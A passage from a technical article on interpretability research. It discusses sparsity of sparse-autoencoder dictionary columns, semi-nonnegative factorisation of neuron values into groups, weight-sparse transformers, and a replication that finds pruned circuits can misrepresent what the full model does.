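When an activation lies on the diagonal between two neurons, a single column along that diagonal reconstructs it exactly but uses both neurons. A column on neuron 1 alone misses half of the squared length. Two single-neuron columns are also exact, but they require two active features instead of one. This last dictionary is just the list of neurons, so an SAE limited to one neuron per column can at best return the polysemantic units it was meant to replace.

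With only one column available, the penalty doesn't pull it gradually towards a neuron. Let c be the feature's average squared activation over all tokens, and let φ be the angle between the column and the diagonal. Leaving out the activation penalty, the average loss is

c sin²φ + √2 μ cos φ

Between the diagonal (φ = 0) and a neuron's axis (φ = 45°), the lowest value is always at one of the two ends. The column stays on the diagonal while μ is below about 1.21c and jumps to a single neuron above that.

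This makes the result depend on how common the feature is. A feature that is active with strength 10 on 1% of tokens has c = 1, while one that is active with the same strength on 0.01% of tokens has c = 0.01. If μ is 0.1, the common feature keeps both neurons and the rare one keeps only one, although the two features are equally diagonal. A column in such a dictionary might therefore be sparse only because its feature is rare. Multiplying each column's penalty by its feature's average squared activation would remove this bias.

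A hard limit treats rare and common features alike, but it can discard much of a column's weight. For the dense features in Nanda's dictionary, keeping only the ten largest weights in each column would remove more than 65% of its squared weight. Retraining could recover some of this by dividing a feature's neurons among several columns, but that would again increase the number of active features per token.

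Sparse columns also don't guarantee sparse rows. If each of m columns has s nonzero weights, the n rows have sm/n on average. With ten neurons per feature, a dictionary of the size Nanda used would still average 80 nonzero weights per row, and the rows for neurons that many features share would have more.

### Sparse dictionaries in signal processing

Researchers were making both the dictionary and the activations sparse before SAEs were used on language models. Rubinstein, Zibulevsky and Elad (2010), in *Double Sparsity*, write the dictionary as D = ΦA, where Φ is a fixed set of base patterns and A is a sparse matrix that combines them. They wanted dictionaries that are compact and quick to apply but can still adapt to example data. A neuron-sparse SAE dictionary is the special case where each base pattern is a single neuron, so Φ is the identity matrix and D = A.

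Later work imposes the sparsity in different ways. *Deep Double Sparsity Encoder* (2016) allows at most s nonzero entries in each column, and lists stability under noise and less overfitting among the advantages. *Learning Doubly Sparse Explicitly Conditioned Transforms* (2026) limits the number of nonzero entries in the whole matrix. In an SAE, a whole-matrix limit would let some features stay dense as long as others used very few neurons.

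In signal processing, researchers choose base patterns that already describe their signals efficiently. It is less clear whether neurons are a good base for a language model's features, but the high kurtosis of Nanda's columns suggests that neurons are at least better than random directions.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) comes fairly close to testing this. It penalizes the absolute (L1) or squared (L2) weights of both the encoder and the decoder. On images of handwritten digits, where the rows of the dictionary are pixels, the L1 penalty raised the share of features that recurred across seeds from 1.7% to 14.1%. In this experiment, the columns had length 1, and the encoder and decoder started from the same weights.

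Jedryszek and Crook ran their language-model experiments on the residual stream of Pythia 70M, so the rows weren't neurons. They mainly used the L2 penalty, which has no effect on columns of fixed length and so acts only on the encoder. Among features that remained in use, the share recurring across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But in the SAE they examined most closely, only 1,699 of 16,384 features remained in use. They suspect much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, and they didn't test an ordinary SAE of that size for comparison. The result suggests weight penalties can make SAEs more repeatable, but it is not evidence about neuron-sparse columns.

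### Factorising neuron values into groups

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, build the limit on neurons into a method that has no encoder. They run text through a language model and put one MLP layer's neuron values in a matrix A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token. They then look for two matrices whose product is close to A:

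A ≈ ZY

Z has a row for each neuron and a column for each feature, like the dictionary D. Y contains each feature's activation on each token. The entries of Z can have either sign, but those of Y can't be negative, so the method is called semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF). The older, fully nonnegative version also requires A and Z to be nonnegative. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, that makes it unsuitable for activations with negative values.

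The algorithm alternates between the two matrices.

1. Fill Z with normally distributed random numbers and Y with random numbers between 0 and 1.
2. Hold Y fixed and set Z to AYᵀ(YYᵀ + εI)⁻¹, where ε is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable.
3. In each column of Z, keep the 1% of entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
4. Hold Z fixed and multiply each entry of Y by the matching entry of √(([ZᵀA]₊ + [ZᵀZ]₋Y) / ([ZᵀA]₋ + [ZᵀZ]₊Y)). The signs ₊ and ₋ stand for the sizes of a matrix's positive and negative entries, and the division and square root apply entry by entry.
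5. Rescale each feature's activations to length 1, adjust its column of Z so that ZY stays the same, and return to step 2.

Step 2 is the same regression that gives an SAE's decoder when the activations are fixed, except that it has no offset. It would produce dense columns for the same reasons, but step 3 makes them sparse.

Step 4 moves each activation towards the value with the smallest squared error, without letting it go below zero. For example, if one feature on one token has ZᵀA = 6, ZᵀZ = 4 and a current activation of 1, the activation is multiplied by √(6/4) ≈ 1.22 and becomes 1.22. The next factor is √(6/4.9) ≈ 1.11, which raises it to 1.36, and further steps bring it to the best value, 6/4 = 1.5. If ZᵀA were −6, the numerator would be zero and so would the activation.

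A limit of 1% still lets each feature use 143 of the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B. If those 143 neurons had equal weights, the top ten would hold only 7% of the squared weight, and the feature would be dense by Nanda's rule. But its kurtosis would be about 100, far above the 3 of a random direction.

Shafran and colleagues also tried limits of 5% and 10%, and describe 1% as the best of the three. Their results clearly support this for steering, where 1% had the highest average score in all five layers tested. But in the test of whether features respond to the concepts in their labels, 10% did better than 1% in four of the six layers, and scores varied widely between features.

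### How the neuron groups compare with SAEs

For the label test, GPT-4o-mini described each feature from the text that activated it most, then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five that didn't. A feature's score was the logarithm of the ratio of its average similarity to the fitting sentences to its average similarity to the others. More than three quarters of the SNMF features scored above zero. Overall, they did about as well as public SAEs trained on the MLP's output, and better than SAEs with 100 features trained on the same neuron values.

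For the steering test, the researchers amplified a feature while the model continued the words "I think that". GPT-4o-mini scored the continuations on fluency and on how well they expressed the feature's concept. SNMF features beat both kinds of SAE in every layer tested. They also often matched or beat directions computed from labelled examples. Each of those directions was the average activation on sentences about the concept minus the average on neutral sentences.

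The comparison has some weaknesses. The SNMF features came from only 200 sentences, which GPT-4o-mini had written to illustrate 20 concepts. Features learned from such clean examples may be easier to label and steer with than features randomly chosen from an SAE trained on ordinary text. The small SAEs used the same 200 sentences, but Shafran and colleagues found them hard to train and went through 252 of them to find usable settings. Weak penalties gave features that were active too often, and strong ones left many features unused. Neither test measures how accurately ZY reconstructs the neuron values, so it is unclear how much the 1% limit reduces that accuracy.

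The other limitation is scale, since the main tests used only 100 to 400 features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that large-scale comparisons between SNMF and SAEs remain limited. With a 1% limit, the average neuron has one nonzero weight when there are 100 features, but it would have about 328 with 32,768 features, and reading its row would again mean looking through a long list.

### Related features share neurons

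A long row is easier to understand if its features are related. Shafran and colleagues tested this with the days of the week. They took the strongest neurons in each day's column and counted how many each pair of features shared. All seven days shared a core group of neurons, and Saturday and Sunday shared additional ones. The days shared few neurons with randomly chosen features.

The researchers then amplified these groups in GPT-2 Large. Amplifying the core group raised the logits of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons used by only one day raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the logits of the others, with two small exceptions among 42 cases. A core neuron's row would therefore contain weights from seven features, but "days of the week" would reasonably describe all seven.

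Factorising Z itself into fewer features revealed the same kind of structure more broadly. This merged specific features into general ones, such as Saturday and Sunday into the weekend. In Llama 3.1 8B, the tokens a general feature promoted most included 46% of those promoted by its specific features, compared with 5% for unrelated features. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 37% and 0%.

Larger SAEs often split one feature into several specific ones. Shafran and colleagues suggest that this may reflect how a model builds specific concepts from shared neurons, rather than a side effect of training the SAE. The weekday experiment supports this suggestion, because the neurons had different effects when amplified separately.

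### Language models with mostly zero weights

The weights of an ordinary language model are dense too, since each neuron reads from and writes to every coordinate of the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models in which most of these weights are zero. Each neuron can then use only a few coordinates, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many of them. The aim is to make the model's own neurons and coordinates readable without a separate dictionary.

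One method keeps only the largest weights in every matrix after each training step and sets the others to zero. Training starts with dense matrices, and the number of nonzero weights is lowered over the first half. A zeroed weight can return if training makes it large enough. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. For a residual stream 2,048 numbers wide, that would leave an average of two input weights per neuron, so the method makes an exception and keeps at least four nonzero values for each neuron. It also keeps only the strongest quarter of the activations at each point in the model.

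The models were trained on Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. Their pruning method learns an on-off switch for every node (a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes one residual coordinate). It minimises a combination of the task's loss and the number of nodes left on. Nodes that are off are held at their average over the training data. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of a dense model with the same overall loss.

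The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Near the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second, which determines the closing mark the model writes. The two neurons and two attention channels in the circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model in total, so most of their connections are not used in this task.

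Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a second head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The researchers reasoned that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and that a very long list should lower it. Both changes made the complete model choose the wrong ending, which is good evidence that the circuit describes how the model makes this choice.

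Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar capability, both to train and to run. This is partly because fast matrix multiplication relies on solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that multiply these blocks have about 16 times the throughput of the other units. With the total number of parameters fixed, setting more of them to zero gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

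Gao and colleagues don't expect weight-sparse models to match the most capable models, so they also tried using one to study an ordinary dense model. They trained a weight-sparse model to match an already trained dense model, along with maps that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second test, on predicting a colon, showed a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary.

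### When a readable circuit is wrong

A 2026 replication trained weight-sparse models on simple stories and pruned them for three language tasks. On two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, deciding between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits looked readable, but the replication gives several reasons to doubt that they show what the unpruned model does.

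The most striking example is a nonsense task in which the model has to write "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes got over 95% of cases right, though the model had no reason to have learned the task. The sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten nodes to reach a similar loss. The search can therefore assemble a circuit for a behaviour the model doesn't have, although it needs more nodes.

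Even for real tasks, the circuits sometimes worked differently from the complete model. One attention head looked back specifically at the name in the complete model, but in the pruned circuit it attended equally to every token and succeeded only because the remaining nodes were nearly inactive except on names. Some nodes also changed meaning. One was negative on female names in the circuit but positive on male names in the complete model.

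These differences affect predictions on new text. In one task, the prompt names two people and the correct pronoun, "him" or "her", refers to the first. All the prompts used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by predicting the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second person. When both people had the same gender, the largest model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it must have been using the first name. Of 100 pruning runs with different seeds, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those circuits almost always failed on the same-gender prompts.

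One likely cause is the normalisation before the model's output, which rescales the residual vector to a fixed length. Suppose 20 nodes each add 0.5 in the direction of the right answer, for a total of 10, and everything else in the vector has length 40. After rescaling to length 1, the right answer's part is 10/√(10² + 40²) ≈ 0.24. If a circuit keeps only two of the 20 nodes and reduces everything else to length 2, that part rises to 1/√(1² + 2²) ≈ 0.45, so the answer looks stronger even though most of the evidence for it is gone. Circuits found using the complete model's scaling factors were much larger. They generalised better in the largest model but worse in a smaller one, so normalisation can't be the whole explanation.

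The replication set removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues fixed them at their averages. The replication's author later thought that using averages might have made the circuits more faithful but added about 100 nodes to the one for the pronoun task.

Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits fail the strictest tests of faithfulness. But they argued that fixing nodes at their averages was unlikely to make circuits look better than they are, because unrealistic activations should harm performance much more often than they help. The nonsense task exposes a weakness in this argument, at least for zeroed nodes, because the search selects for the rare combinations that help.

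A commenter on the replication reported similar problems when pruning another kind of circuit. With enough nodes to remove, one can choose a set whose effects cancel to give the desired answer. The commenter recommended removing random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, since a faithful circuit should work whichever of them are missing. They suspected that recent neuron circuits might have the same problem but hadn't checked. Arora and colleagues rank neurons by score instead of searching for the combination with the lowest loss, so their circuits are probably less prone to this problem.

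### Whether dense links come from the model or the method

Shafran and colleagues left the language models unchanged and still found features that people can label and steer with, each using at most 1% of the neurons in the larger models. At least some of the spread in ordinary SAE columns therefore seems to come from the SAE method. It isn't clear how much, because the factorisation could do well at labelling and steering and still miss something that the model spreads over the other 99% of neurons.

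Gao and colleagues changed the model and used the same pruning method on sparse and dense versions. The 16-fold difference they found suggests that ordinary training spreads a task over more connections than necessary. The replication supports the direction of this result but makes its size uncertain, because unfaithful pruning may shrink circuits more in one kind of model than in the other. Even in the sparse models, some concepts remained spread over several nodes that also did other things. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful to a model.

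Sparse connections inside a model wouldn't necessarily give a sparse dictionary. If a thousand neurons each took input from the same coordinate through a single weight, their activations would all change together, and a feature that follows that coordinate would have a thousand nonzero entries in its dictionary column.

Training the same kind of SAE on the neurons of a sparse and a dense model with equal loss would better distinguish the two explanations. If only the sparse model's columns were concentrated, the spread in the dense one would come largely from the model. Adding the column penalty to the dense model's SAE would test the other explanation. If its columns became much shorter while the reconstruction, the number of active features and the model's predictions barely changed, most of the spread would come from the usual SAE loss.
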